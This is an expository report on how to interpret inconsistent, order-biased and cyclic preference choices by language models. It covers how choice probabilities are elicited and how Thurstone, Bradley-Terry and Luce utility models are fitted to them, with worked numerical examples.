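# Interpreting noise and intransitivity in language model preference judgments

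## What an inconsistent choice can mean

A preference judgment is an answer to the question of which of two options is better. Psychologists and economists have long asked people for such judgments. Researchers now ask large language models for them, to find out which outcomes a model favours and whether its choices are consistent enough to count as values. Often the choices are only loosely consistent. A model may give two different answers to the same question, and its answers to several questions may form a cycle in which it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

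Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, put questions of this sort to 23 models. Each prompt described two outcomes, labelled A and B, and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only the letter as an answer. The 500 outcomes on their list included receiving a kayak, receiving a horse and a 10% fall in global poverty. For most experiments they ran each prompt ten times, because a model's answer can vary from run to run. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, and the software draws one word at random according to those probabilities.

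Suppose a model is asked ten times to choose between a kayak (option A) and a horse (option B), and it answers A seven times. The model may have no preference for kayaks, since a fair coin comes up heads at least seven times in ten tosses about 17% of the time. Even if it does slightly prefer them, the three answers for the horse still need an explanation, and there are several quite different possibilities.

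### Preferences, utilities and cycles

In decision theory, a preference relation records, pair by pair, which option a chooser prefers (such as "kayak over horse") or whether the chooser is indifferent. The relation is complete if every pair has an entry. Indifference counts as an entry, but a pair has none if the chooser has no answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. A prompt that accepts only "A" or "B" hides such gaps because it produces a letter even for a pair with no entry.

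A preference relation is transitive if, whenever the kayak is preferred to the horse and the horse to the parrot, the kayak is also preferred to the parrot. A utility function gives each option a number so that the preferred option in any pair has the higher one. Kayak 3, horse 2 and parrot 1 would work, and so would 100, 5 and 1, because only the order matters. Such numbers cannot exist without transitivity, and for a finite list of options they exist whenever the relation is complete and transitive, as Tversky (1969) pointed out in *Intransitivity of Preferences*.

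A cycle is the simplest way to break transitivity. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that has to choose among three military targets. Hitting target A would make civilians watch soldiers die, hitting B would wreck an ally's tanks, and hitting C would destroy a religious site. The model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. Even if its stated reason for each judgment is persuasive, no three scores for wrongness can fit all three judgments, because A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A. A chooser with cyclic preferences can also become a money pump. As Gustafsson (2022) explains in *Money-Pump Arguments*, the chooser pays a little to swap each option for one it prefers and ends up with its first option and less money, unless it foresees the whole series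 of offers and refuses.

Real models produce such circles. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave gpt-oss-20b dilemmas in which a runaway car must hit one of two people. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and, by a wide margin, the old woman rather than the athlete.

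A plain preference relation records only one verdict per pair, so it cannot express "by a wide margin". Tversky instead defined preference through a choice probability, written P(x over y), which is the probability that the chooser picks x when the alternative is y. P(x over y) and P(y over x) add up to 1, and x counts as preferred when P(x over y) is above one half. The seven answers out of ten give an estimate of 0.7 for P(kayak over horse), but with so few answers, any true value from about 0.35 to 0.93 remains plausible. A language model's choice probabilities, unlike a person's, can also be read directly from its output without drawing any samples, as Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) do in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*. The resulting probability is exact, but only for the wording, option order and software settings used.

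None of this requires a view about what goes on inside the chooser. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, without reference to mental states. Work on language models mostly takes a similar approach. Chawla and his co-authors mean by "preference" only that a model's behaviour looks as if it came from an ordering, and Song's group says it is not trying to recover a cognitive process. This report also uses "preference" to describe choice behaviour, which implies nothing about whether a model feels or experiences anything.

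### Six explanations for the same answers

The simplest explanation is that the model has one ranking, with the kayak above the horse, and three of the ten answers were slips. Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, call this response noise, meaning error that enters after the chooser has compared the options. In people it comes from causes such as inattention and miscalculation. When a language model answers a fixed prompt immediately, the noise comes from the random draw, because the computed probabilities are the same every time. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely word. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word, so all ten answers would be A. An experimenter can therefore remove this noise across samples without changing anything we would want to call a value.

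People choose less consistently when two options are close in value, a pattern that *Stochastic heuristics for decisions under risk and uncertainty* describes across a wide variety of tasks. A seven-to-three split between the kayak and the horse may therefore mean that the chooser is nearly indifferent between them.

A chooser may instead fail to tell the options apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of 1,000 cups of coffee in a row, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, yet a person who dislikes sugar clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Someone who is indifferent notices a difference and does not mind it, whereas this coffee drinker would mind the difference if she could detect it. Indifference and the inability to tell options apart can both push the choice probability for a single pair towards one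 half, so that probability alone does not distinguish them. Questions with a right answer help by ruling out indifference. Chawla and colleagues also asked models which of two isotopes has the longer half-life, and a model that wavers on this question either lacks the fact or cannot resolve the difference. A choice between kayaks and horses has no right answer, so indifference cannot be ruled out in the same way.

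All three explanations so far assume a single ranking. But the chooser might have several and use a different one each time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, tell the story of a doctoral student who offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places three times a week. She picks the alumni centre over the library two thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two thirds of the time. It looks like a perfect cycle. In fact she always picks whichever place is nearer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in three buildings:

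| Day | Nearest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

Every row is transitive, and the cycle appears only when the student adds up the days. If a language model works like this, averaging its answers produces a ranking, or a cycle, that no single answer followed. Chawla and colleagues think many models work like this because their training text comes from millions of people with incompatible values, and later training adds the judgments of many human raters. That explanation is plausible, but it is not yet evidence that separate rankings exist.

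A model's answer may also have little to do with the content of the options. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car. It answered A, and when they swapped the two options it answered A again. With $10,000 on offer it took the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it took the car in both orders. They conclude that "always pick A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to give a letter. They also show that averaging over both orders makes a utility function fit the choices of many models better. But a bias towards the letter A that decides the answer only when the options are close in value would produce the same answers, and averaging would cancel that bias too. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) argues that a model that is indifferent and has no bias towards the first option should give each label half the probability. GPT-4o's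 repeated "A" does not meet this standard, yet its average over the two orders is also one half. A researcher who keeps only the average therefore cannot tell whether the model chose at random or always chose A.

The order in which options are presented can affect more than near-ties. Wasson and colleagues tested five models on pairs of moral violations. Reversing the order changed either the ranking or the pattern of cycles that prevented a ranking in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, the violation that Grok had ranked as the worst of seven fell to sixth.

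The remaining case is a chooser whose preferences really are cyclic, which can happen without much confusion. Tversky describes an employer who hires the more intelligent of two applicants unless their IQs are within three points of each other. The employer considers that gap too small to trust and hires the more experienced applicant instead. Suppose three applicants have IQs of 120, 122 and 124, and six, four and two years of experience. The first beats the second on experience, the second beats the third on experience, and the third beats the first on IQ. The employer has applied the rule correctly each time and can repeat the same cycle indefinitely.

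Tversky then screened 18 Harvard students for people who choose this way, kept the eight who seemed likely to, and showed them each pair of five gambles 20 times. From each gamble to the next, the payoff fell slightly and the chance of winning rose. One student took the higher payoff in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose the last gamble over the first 85% of the time. For five of the eight students, Tversky could reject at the 5% level the hypothesis that their majority choices were transitive. His study became the standard evidence for cyclic preference in people. Regenwetter and colleagues later reanalysed his data and those of more than 20 other studies, and found that switching between rankings, as with the adviser, could explain most of them. Violations of that account were about as frequent as chance would produce. A few cycles in a model's answers are likewise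 weak evidence, by themselves, that its preferences are cyclic.

Choices can be noisy without forming cycles. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* reports on people with injuries to a part of the frontal lobe who chose between artworks, between brands and between gambles, with 15 repetitions of each pair. Their answers varied, but every patient's choices fit a probabilistic form of transitivity.

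### Sharper choices or steadier values

Several of these explanations can hold at once, which can make comparisons between choosers misleading. Bhatia and Loomes give a hypothetical example in which a man and a woman each choose repeatedly between $5 for certain and an even chance of $10 or nothing. He gambles 53% of the time and she gambles 47% of the time, so he seems to be the one who enjoys risk. But if his attitude to risk fluctuates from one choice to the next while hers stays fixed, the same percentages can come from a man who is, on average, more cautious than she is. The difference in their choices would then reflect how much his preferences vary, not which of them likes risk more on average.

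Mazeika and colleagues found that larger language models answer less noisily and that their preferences contain fewer cycles. They take the drop in noise as a sign that coherent values are emerging. That may be right, but noise could also fall if larger models had much the same values as small ones and made fewer errors in judging which option those values favor.

If you weigh a 500-gram bag of flour and then a 510-gram bag on a worn kitchen balance, and each reading is typically off by 14 grams in either direction, the heavier bag will read heavier only about seven times in ten. On a laboratory balance accurate to a gram, it will read heavier practically every time. The bags weigh the same as before, but the laboratory balance has better discriminability, meaning that it more reliably tells apart two weights that differ by a given amount.

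Repeating the same prompt measures a language model's discriminability, but not its stability. Testing stability requires changing the wording, the task or the surrounding context and checking whether the rankings stay the same. The two properties can vary separately. A laboratory balance on a sloping table may show the lighter bag as the heavier one on every weighing, while a worn kitchen balance might be equally noisy on every table. Similarly, a model that answers A ten times out of ten to one prompt may still answer differently when the wording changes.

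A bag of flour has a weight whether or not anyone weighs it, and a certified set of weights can establish how much two bags differ. The analogy fails here because no such standard exists for how much more a model values a kayak than a horse, and this matters for everything measured this way. If P(kayak over horse) rises from 0.7 in a small model to 0.95 in a large one, the large model may be telling the options apart more sharply, or the difference in how much it values them may be larger. Either could produce the same probability, so that number alone can't distinguish them.

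## Eliciting choice probabilities from a model

A probability such as P(kayak over horse) = 0.7 depends on how researchers elicit it. They must choose the prompt wording, the order and labels of the options, the temperature, the number of repetitions, whether the model may reason first, and how to handle refusals. If they vary one of these and pool the answers, its effect adds to the noise in the fitted statistical model, whereas holding it fixed makes its effect look like part of the preference.

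### Writing the prompt

The usual format is a forced choice, such as the A-or-B question used by Mazeika and colleagues. Wasson and colleagues label two situations 1 and 2 and ask which is morally worse. The direction of the question affects how to interpret the results. In the runaway-car dilemmas of Chawla and colleagues, the model names the person to sacrifice, so the "winner" of a comparison is the one who dies, and a high fitted utility means the model gives that person little protection.

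Each pair should appear in both orders. In the A-or-B question, the first option is always A, so swapping the options changes both an outcome's place and its letter. Averaging over the two orders balances out a bias from either one, but it can't show which is responsible, and researchers disagree about that. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites one study in which the label mattered more than the position, and another that found a bias towards "A" in 43 models even when the order of options was randomized. Separating the two effects takes four versions of each question, with both orders of the options and both label assignments for each order.

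Chawla's group instead labels the options in each pair with two randomly drawn letters of the alphabet, so that a bias towards the letter A doesn't favour the same options throughout. But if each option keeps its letter when the order changes, a bias towards one letter still skews the result for that pair. These errors should largely cancel out across the 1,225 pairs that 50 items make.

The same group uses four wordings for each task. For jokes, the prompt uses either "select" or "determine", with or without a line telling the model that it is a professional comedian. Showing each pair in both orders makes eight prompts per pair. The comedian line arguably changes the meaning of the question, since a comedian may find different jokes funny. If so, varying it tests stability rather than noise.

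Mazeika's group tested its prompts by changing the labels (Red and Blue, 1 and 2, X and Y), adding typos, and translating the questions into six other languages. The utilities fitted for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini correlated strongly across these versions. However, each utility draws on many comparisons, so the correlations do not show that individual answers stay the same when the labels change.

### Temperature and the number of samples

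For a one-letter answer, temperature raises the odds to the power of one over the temperature. If a model favours the kayak by 7 to 3 at temperature 1, the odds at temperature 0.5 become 49 to 9, and the choice probability rises from 0.70 to 0.84. At temperature 2 it is 0.60. Temperature changes how decisive the model is even when the model and prompt stay the same, so comparing noise between two models makes sense only at the same temperature.

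Mazeika and colleagues report that their fitted utilities barely depend on temperature, with correlations above 0.99. Stretching a scale uniformly doesn't change a correlation, so this result means that the ranking and relative spacing of the outcomes stay nearly the same when the temperature changes. The noise in the answers could still change a lot.

Sampling adds an error of its own. If the true choice probability is p and the experimenter draws n independent answers, the share of answers for that option has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n):

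| True choice probability | 10 samples | 20 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Ten samples per pair are too few to reliably distinguish a true probability of 0.5 from one of 0.7, because the standard error of the difference between the two estimates is 0.21, slightly more than the difference itself. The formula is also misleading when the estimated probability is near 0 or 1. If the model chooses the kayak ten times out of ten, the estimated standard error is zero, but a 95% confidence interval still extends down to 0.69. If it chooses the kayak 100 times out of 100, the interval extends down to 0.96.

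Drawing more samples from one prompt doesn't show how choice probabilities vary between prompts. An experimenter who can collect 80 answers per pair could draw them all from a single prompt and estimate that prompt's choice probability precisely. Drawing ten answers from each of eight prompts that differ in order and wording would give a less precise estimate for each prompt, but would show whether order and wording matter.

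### Reading the first token

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each label is a single token, the experimenter can read the choice probability from the model's output before the software samples a token. Wasson's group looks up the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the first token of the reply. Commercial services return probabilities for only the most likely tokens (between 5 and 20 in this study), which is enough as long as both labels are among them. The group then divides each label's probability by the sum of the two. If "1" has 0.69 and "2" has 0.30, the choice probability for the first situation is 0.69/0.99, or about 0.70.

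That division is harmless only if the two labels hold nearly all the probability. They did here, with an average of 98.4% for Llama 4, 98.9% for Gemini, and 99.99% for GPT-5.2, Grok and DeepSeek. First-token readings were less reliable in older models. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the label favoured at the first token with the answer in the full reply, and the two differed more than 60% of the time for Llama2-7b-Chat. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that the same model scored 34.9% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, by its first tokens and 43.1% by its written answers. Anyone who reads first tokens should therefore report the combined probability of the labels and compare some of the readings with full replies.

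Where the method works, it removes sampling error completely, so one reading is equivalent to an unlimited number of samples. The model's own uncertainty remains. A reading of 0.70 means that the model would give the other answer 30% of the time at temperature 1, however many readings are taken. The method also restricts which models a study can include. Wasson and colleagues left out Anthropic's Claude, which does not provide these probabilities, and ran all five of their models with reasoning switched off.

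### Reasoning and refusals

When a model reasons before answering, each token of its reasoning is sampled, and different passages of reasoning can lead to different conclusions. The choice probability is then an average over all the passages the model might write, weighted by how likely each one is. The probability of the first answer token after a single passage is a poor estimate of this average, because the kayak might get 0.99 after one passage and 0.01 after another. The experimenter therefore has to sample whole replies, and the standard errors in the table apply again.

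Reasoning can also shift a model's average rating. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had five models compare pairs of cover letters that differed in the cultural values they expressed, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for a rationale before the rating changed the mean significantly on three of six cultural dimensions. So the probabilities with and without reasoning are separate quantities, and one can't substitute for the other.

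Some replies contain no choice. Chawla's group discards any output that does not name one of the two labels, which is reasonable when such outputs are rare. But if 40 of 100 replies choose the kayak, 10 choose the horse and 50 decline, discarding the refusals gives P(kayak over horse) = 0.80 and splitting them evenly gives 0.65, and neither figure shows that the model declined half the time.

A forced-choice prompt can hide how often a model has no clear preference. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when comparing abstract values such as privacy and truthfulness. Depending on the model, these made up between 48% and 100% of the answers. Rankings of the values based only on the decisive answers agreed better with the models' forced choices in concrete dilemmas than rankings based on forced answers did. For Llama 3.1 405B,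 the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. This suggests that many of the forced answers to the abstract questions carried little information about the ranking. Offering the neutral answers in the dilemmas too lowered the correlation to zero or below for many models, because too few decisive choices remained to rank the values.

### What averaging over orders hides

Averaging over orders gives 0.5 both for a model that always answers A and for one that tosses a fair coin, but the answers in each order tell the two apart. Let p₁ be the probability of choosing the kayak when it comes first and p₂ the probability when it comes second, with average p. The variance of a single answer, p(1 − p), splits exactly into two parts:

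- the average of p₁(1 − p₁) and p₂(1 − p₂), which is randomness within an order
- ((p₁ − p₂)/2)², which comes from the order itself

Both models have a total variance of 0.25. The coin's variance is all within each order, while the variance of the model that always answers A is all between the two orders, because p₁ is 1 and p₂ is 0. With ten samples in each order, the model that always answers A chooses the kayak exactly 10 times out of 20 in every run, whereas the coin does so in 18% of runs. An analyst who pools the 20 answers and fits a utility model will treat the variance in both cases as noise.

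Averaging over the two orders also makes preferences look weaker than they are. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derived this in *OSCAR* for language models that judge which of two responses is better. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good responses 90% of the time, so that position multiplies the odds for whichever response comes first by 9. If quality alone would favour response x by 7 to 3, the odds of the judge picking x are 21 to 1 when x comes first, a probability of 0.95, and 7 to 27 when x comes second, a probability of 0.21. The average is 0.58, but without the position effect the probability would be 0.70.

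For options close in quality, Liu's group shows that averaging over the two orders multiplies the judge's apparent sensitivity to quality by about 1 − D², where D is the probability of picking the first of two equal responses minus the probability of picking the second. Here D is 0.8, so only 36% of the sensitivity remains. On real data from 15 judges, the observed loss closely matched this prediction. A strong position effect can therefore make a judge seem insensitive to quality, even in a study that balances its orders perfectly.

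The remedy is to record the order in which items are shown and give position its own term in the statistical model. *DIAL* (2026) gives the condition under which this term can be separated from the item scores, and showing a single pair in both orders is enough to meet it. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) shows that simple arithmetic can separate the two when verdicts are graded. If A is the item shown first, and "A slightly better" counts as +1 and "B slightly better" as −1, then half the difference between the verdicts in the two orders measures the preference, and half their sum measures the position effect. A judge that returns "A slightly better" both times gets a preference of 0 and a position effect of 1.

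### Indifference or habit

This arithmetic doesn't settle whether GPT-4o kept answering "A" for the car and the $3,000 because it was indifferent, as Mazeika and colleagues believe, or because a habit of answering "A" overrode weak preferences, as critics believe. Mazeika's group also looked at five randomly chosen pairs on which each of two models was unsure. GPT-4o tended to choose A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favored B. Averaging improved the fit on held-out choices (those not used in the fitting), which the group considers strong evidence for indifference.

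A habit of choosing option A could produce the car answers even if it were equally strong for every pair. Suppose it multiplies the odds for option A by 20. At $3,000, where the model values the money and the car about equally, it answers A 95% of the time in both orders. At $10,000, suppose the content favours the money by 400 to 1. The model then almost always takes the money when it is option A, and takes it 95% of the time when it is option B. At $1,000, the same happens in favour of the car. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that position bias is strongest when the options are close in quality, which both readings predict.

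The improvement in fit does not settle the matter either. A utility model without a position term assigns each pair one probability, whichever option comes first, so order-dependent answers worsen its fit. Averaging over both orders removes this problem, whatever causes the dependence. A good fit also does not by itself show how position affects choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the elicitation procedure on seven newer models and predicted 94% of held-out choices on average. This shows that the choices are systematic, but not how the models choose when two options are nearly tied.

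Psychologists had the same problem in experiments where people say which of two stimuli is stronger. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, compare two accounts. In one, a person is undecided whenever the perceived difference is small, and then guesses, perhaps usually "first". In the other, the person is never undecided but needs less evidence to say "first" than to say "second". Both accounts fit forced choices almost equally well, but researchers can distinguish them by also letting people answer "undecided".

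Khan and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-4o, asking it to compare the value of human lives from 11 countries and presenting every pair in both orders. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" every time. On a four-point scale without the midpoint, some countries scored higher than others. The first result supports the idea that forced choices hide indifference. The second counts against the claim that averaging over both orders recovers it, because an indifferent model that always leaned towards the first option should have given every country the same score. GPT-4o may have slight preferences that it reports only when forced to choose, or training may have taught it to avoid ranking nationalities when a neutral option is available.

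Instructions can produce neutral answers, so a neutral answer is not conclusive evidence of indifference. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) gave judges increasingly strict instructions to ignore citations and similar superficial features. The judges began to declare ties between answers when human annotators had agreed that one was better, though they still told correct answers from wrong ones at least 93% of the time.

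Even on questions with a right answer, where indifference is not a factor, a model that doesn't know the answer may favour a particular letter. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct option of each MMLU question from A through to D. The accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, varied by 15 points with the position, and by 57 points when the prompt included five worked examples without reasoning. For GPT-5.2 with step-by-step reasoning, the gap was 4 points in English and 21 in Chinese. The strength of a position effect therefore depends on the surrounding text and the language, which is easier to explain as a habit than as a consistent way of expressing "no preference". Models with extended reasoning showed almost no position effect, but that may not carry over to the car and the $3,000, where there is no right answer for reasoning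 to find.

Indifference is the least plausible explanation for order bias when a model ignores the content of the options altogether. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), which infers how much models would pay for various features, Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option. If this were indifference, the model would not care about price or any other feature, so it more likely failed at the task. GPT-4o showed little or no order bias in the same study, so indifference remains a plausible explanation for its choices near a tie. The indifference explanation needs to be tested separately for each model.

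The reported strength of a preference can depend on whether a researcher interprets order-driven answers as indifference or as habit. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines whether models prefer text written by models to text written by people. When Llama 3.1 70B judged product descriptions it had written, its choice depended on the order of the options for 72% of the items. It chose the model-written text in 63% of all trials, and in 83% of the items where it made the same choice in both orders. If the order-driven answers express indifference, 63% is the better summary because it includes them. If they reflect a habit, 63% understates the preference, but 83% describes only the minority of items where the choice depended on content.

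## Fitting a utility scale to noisy choices

A list of 500 outcomes contains 124,750 pairs, too many choice probabilities to read one by one. Researchers summarise them by giving each option a number, called its fitted utility, and using a rule to convert the gap between two numbers into a choice probability. Most such rules are random utility models, which treat the chooser as if it drew a new utility for each option at every choice and picked the option with the higher draw. If the kayak's utility averages 2, the horse's averages 1 and both vary, the chooser usually picks the kayak, but sometimes the horse's draw is higher and it picks the horse.

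### Thurstone's law

The oldest of these models dates from 1927 and concerns people comparing weights, shades of grey or samples of handwriting. The psychologist Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, reasoned that a specimen makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it. He called the standard deviation of these impressions the specimen's discriminal dispersion. Let μ(x) be the average utility of option x, σ(x) its standard deviation, and r the correlation between the two draws. Then:

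P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / s), where s² = σ(x)² + σ(y)² − 2rσ(x)σ(y)

Here s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two draws, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With averages of 2 and 1, standard deviations of 1 and no correlation, s is 1.41 and P(kayak over horse) is Φ(0.71), or 0.76.

Thurstone defined the scale as the spacing of specimens that makes their scatter normal. This definition can still fail, because a spacing that makes one specimen's scatter normal must also do so for its neighbours.

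The correlation r reflects influences that affect both draws at once. A generous mood improves the impression of both handwriting samples and makes r positive, while contrast between the two makes it negative. Thurstone set out five cases with increasingly strong assumptions. Case I allows one correlation for the whole set, because a separate one for every pair would leave more unknowns than observations. Case II applies the equation to a group of judges who each compare every pair once. He thought this was safe unless the group was "split in some curious way" by prejudice, and a language model that had absorbed several incompatible rankings would resemble such a group. Case III sets r to zero, Case IV simplifies the arithmetic by assuming that the dispersions are similar, and Case V assumes they are equal.

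The utility model of Mazeika and colleagues has the form of Case III, with a separate average and variance for each outcome. If one option's average is the zero point and its standard deviation is the unit, the model has 2n − 2 unknowns for n options, compared with n − 1 in Case V. Three options give only three choice probabilities for the four unknowns of Case III, so many different scales fit them equally well. Four options give six probabilities for six unknowns, the fewest that could determine the scale.

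Thurstone gives an example in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* of how Case V can mislead. Of three specimens, B has 1.5 times the dispersion of A, and C has 1.5 times the dispersion of B. B lies one of A's standard deviations above A, and C lies one of B's standard deviations above B. People then prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time, although the second gap is 1.5 times as large as the first. An analyst who used Case V would conclude that the gaps were equal. This mistake is hard to detect from the remaining pair. C beats A with a true probability of 0.845, while Case V predicts 0.866, and telling the two figures apart would take about a thousand answers on that pair. In *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, Thurstone later offered a criterion for choosing between Case III and Case V.

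### Bradley-Terry and Luce

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a formula that needs no normal curve. Each option has a positive "worth" w, and its chance of winning is its share of the two worths:

P(x over y) = w(x) / (w(x) + w(y))

If the kayak has a worth of 28 and the horse 12, the kayak wins with probability 28 / (28 + 12), or 70%. Multiplying every worth by ten doesn't change the probabilities. With u(x) = ln w(x) as the utility, the formula becomes 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(x) − u(y)))), which is the logistic curve. Like Case V, it depends only on the difference between the utilities, and it has nearly the same S shape.

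The formula has several inventors. Ernst Zermelo had already used it for chess tournaments in 1929, as Bradley (1982) recounts in *Paired Comparisons*. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects the arguments that lead to it, including a proof that it is the simplest model under one formal measure of simplicity. Because so many different arguments lead to the same formula, a good fit reveals little about how the chooser works.

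The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the Bradley-Terry formula in 1959 from a condition on choices among any number of options. Under his choice axiom, removing some options doesn't change the relative chances of picking the others. If someone picks among a kayak, a horse and a parrot with probabilities 28/43, 12/43 and 3/43, then once the parrot is unavailable, they must pick the kayak with probability 28/40. Luce proved that the axiom holds exactly when each option x has a positive number v(x) such that the chance of picking x from any set is v(x) divided by the sum of v over the set. For two options, this rule is the Bradley-Terry formula.

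The ratio rule also ties together the three pairs that three options make. The odds of x over z equal the odds of x over y times the odds of y over z, which is equivalent to the product rule:

P(x over y) · P(y over z) · P(z over x) = P(y over x) · P(z over y) · P(x over z)

If someone asks each of the three questions once and the answers are independent, the left side is the probability of a cycle in one direction and the right side is the probability of a cycle in the other. With worths of 28, 12 and 3, both are 0.054. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* points out that testing the axiom requires choices from every possible set of options, whereas the product rule covers experiments that use only pairs. A study that asks only A-or-B questions can therefore test the product rule, but not the rest of Luce's theory.

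Luce's axiom, which restricts observable probabilities, and Thurstone's law, which describes hidden draws, coincide for one kind of noise. Yellott (1977) gives a proof in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, and credits it to Holman and Marley. Suppose each option x has an alarm clock that rings at a random time, and the chance that it is still silent at time t is e^(−v(x)t). If V is the sum of all the rates v, the chance that the clock for x rings first is the integral of v(x)e^(−Vt) from t = 0 to infinity, which equals v(x)/V, the ratio rule.

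Minus the logarithm of each ringing time equals ln v(x) plus noise with the same distribution for every option, and the clock that rings first has the highest value. The noise has a Gumbel distribution, also called the double exponential, which is a lopsided bell with cumulative probability exp(−e^(−t)). Luce's rule is therefore a random utility model with Gumbel noise.

Yellott showed that the noise cannot be identified as Gumbel from pairwise choices alone, because other distributions produce exactly the same choice probabilities. Gumbel becomes the only possibility only when the chooser also picks from three options at a time. Noise that raises or lowers all the utilities by the same amount also cannot be detected, because it cancels in every comparison.

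### Near-duplicates

In 1960 the economist Gerard Debreu objected that Luce's rule mishandles similar options. *Debreu's choice model* retells the objection with travellers who split evenly between a car and a blue bus. If a red bus is added that is identical except for its colour, it should take half the blue bus's passengers and none of the car's, leaving the car with one half of the travellers and each bus with one quarter. Luce's rule instead gives each option one third.

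A version of this problem also arises in studies that use only pairs. Suppose a model chooses a kayak over a horse half the time, and chooses "a kayak and $1" over "a kayak" 99% of the time. Bradley-Terry multiplies the odds, 1 to 1 and 99 to 1, and so predicts that the model will choose the kayak with the dollar over the horse 99% of the time. A dollar is unlikely to make that much difference to a choice between a kayak and a horse. Case V makes the same prediction. Case III can avoid it by assigning nearly all the noise to the horse, but this fails if the list also includes "a horse and $1", because the model would presumably choose that over a plain horse 99% of the time too.

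Thurstone's full equation can handle this example. The kayak with the dollar and the kayak without it share almost all their fluctuations, so r is close to 1 for that pair and s is tiny. But this requires a different correlation for each pair, which he had ruled out as insoluble. A list that includes "$1,000" and "$1,010" along with kayaks and horses is likely to cause the same kind of problem.

### A fit by hand

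To see how close Case V and Bradley-Terry are in practice, suppose a language model chooses the kayak over the horse 70% of the time and the horse over the parrot 80% of the time. Both methods convert these percentages into utility gaps, add the gaps, and convert the sum into a prediction of how often the language model will choose the kayak over the parrot. Case V calculates each gap with the inverse of Φ, with s set to 1. Bradley-Terry uses the log odds, which gives gaps of ln(7/3) and ln(4).

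The threshold model that Yellott attributes to Dawkins (1969) has a quite different mechanism. Each option has a fixed threshold, lower for better options, and a single level of excitation varies from moment to moment. In a choice between two options, if the level has passed only one threshold, the chooser takes that option. If it has passed both, the chooser picks one at random with equal probability, and if it has passed neither, the chooser tries again.

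| Model | Gap from 0.70 | Gap from 0.80 | Sum | Predicted P(kayak over parrot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thurstone Case V | 0.524 | 0.842 | 1.366 | 0.914 |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.847 | 1.386 | 2.234 | 0.903 |
| Dawkins's threshold model | 0.511 | 0.916 | 1.427 | 0.880 |

Case V and Bradley-Terry give predictions for the third pair that differ by about one percentage point, and distinguishing the two models would take nearly 3,000 answers on that pair. With ten answers, the choice between them hardly matters. Both also imply that the kayak beats the parrot with a probability of at least 0.80, the larger of the probabilities for the other two pairs.

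The gap between the models widens near certainty. If the first two probabilities are both 0.99, Bradley-Terry predicts that the parrot beats the kayak about once in 10,000 choices, and Case V about once in 600,000. This difference is too small to measure in a taste test, but a researcher can measure it by reading first-token probabilities, so the shape of the curve matters for such data.

Suppose the researcher now asks each of the three questions 100 times, and the third pair comes out at 0.80. No set of worths reproduces 0.70, 0.80 and 0.80 exactly, so the fit can only approximate them. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the worths that make the observed answers most probable. Bradley shows that the fit depends only on each option's total number of wins, and that the best worths make each option's expected number of wins equal its actual number. Here the kayak has 150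 wins, the horse 110 and the parrot 40. The fitted probabilities are 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85, each about five points away from the data.

Case III can match all three figures exactly. One of infinitely many ways is to give the kayak 3.6 times the standard deviation of the horse and the parrot. The kayak's utility would then look unreliable because the larger standard deviation absorbs a discrepancy in the fit, and three pairs are too few to tell whether that utility is actually noisier.

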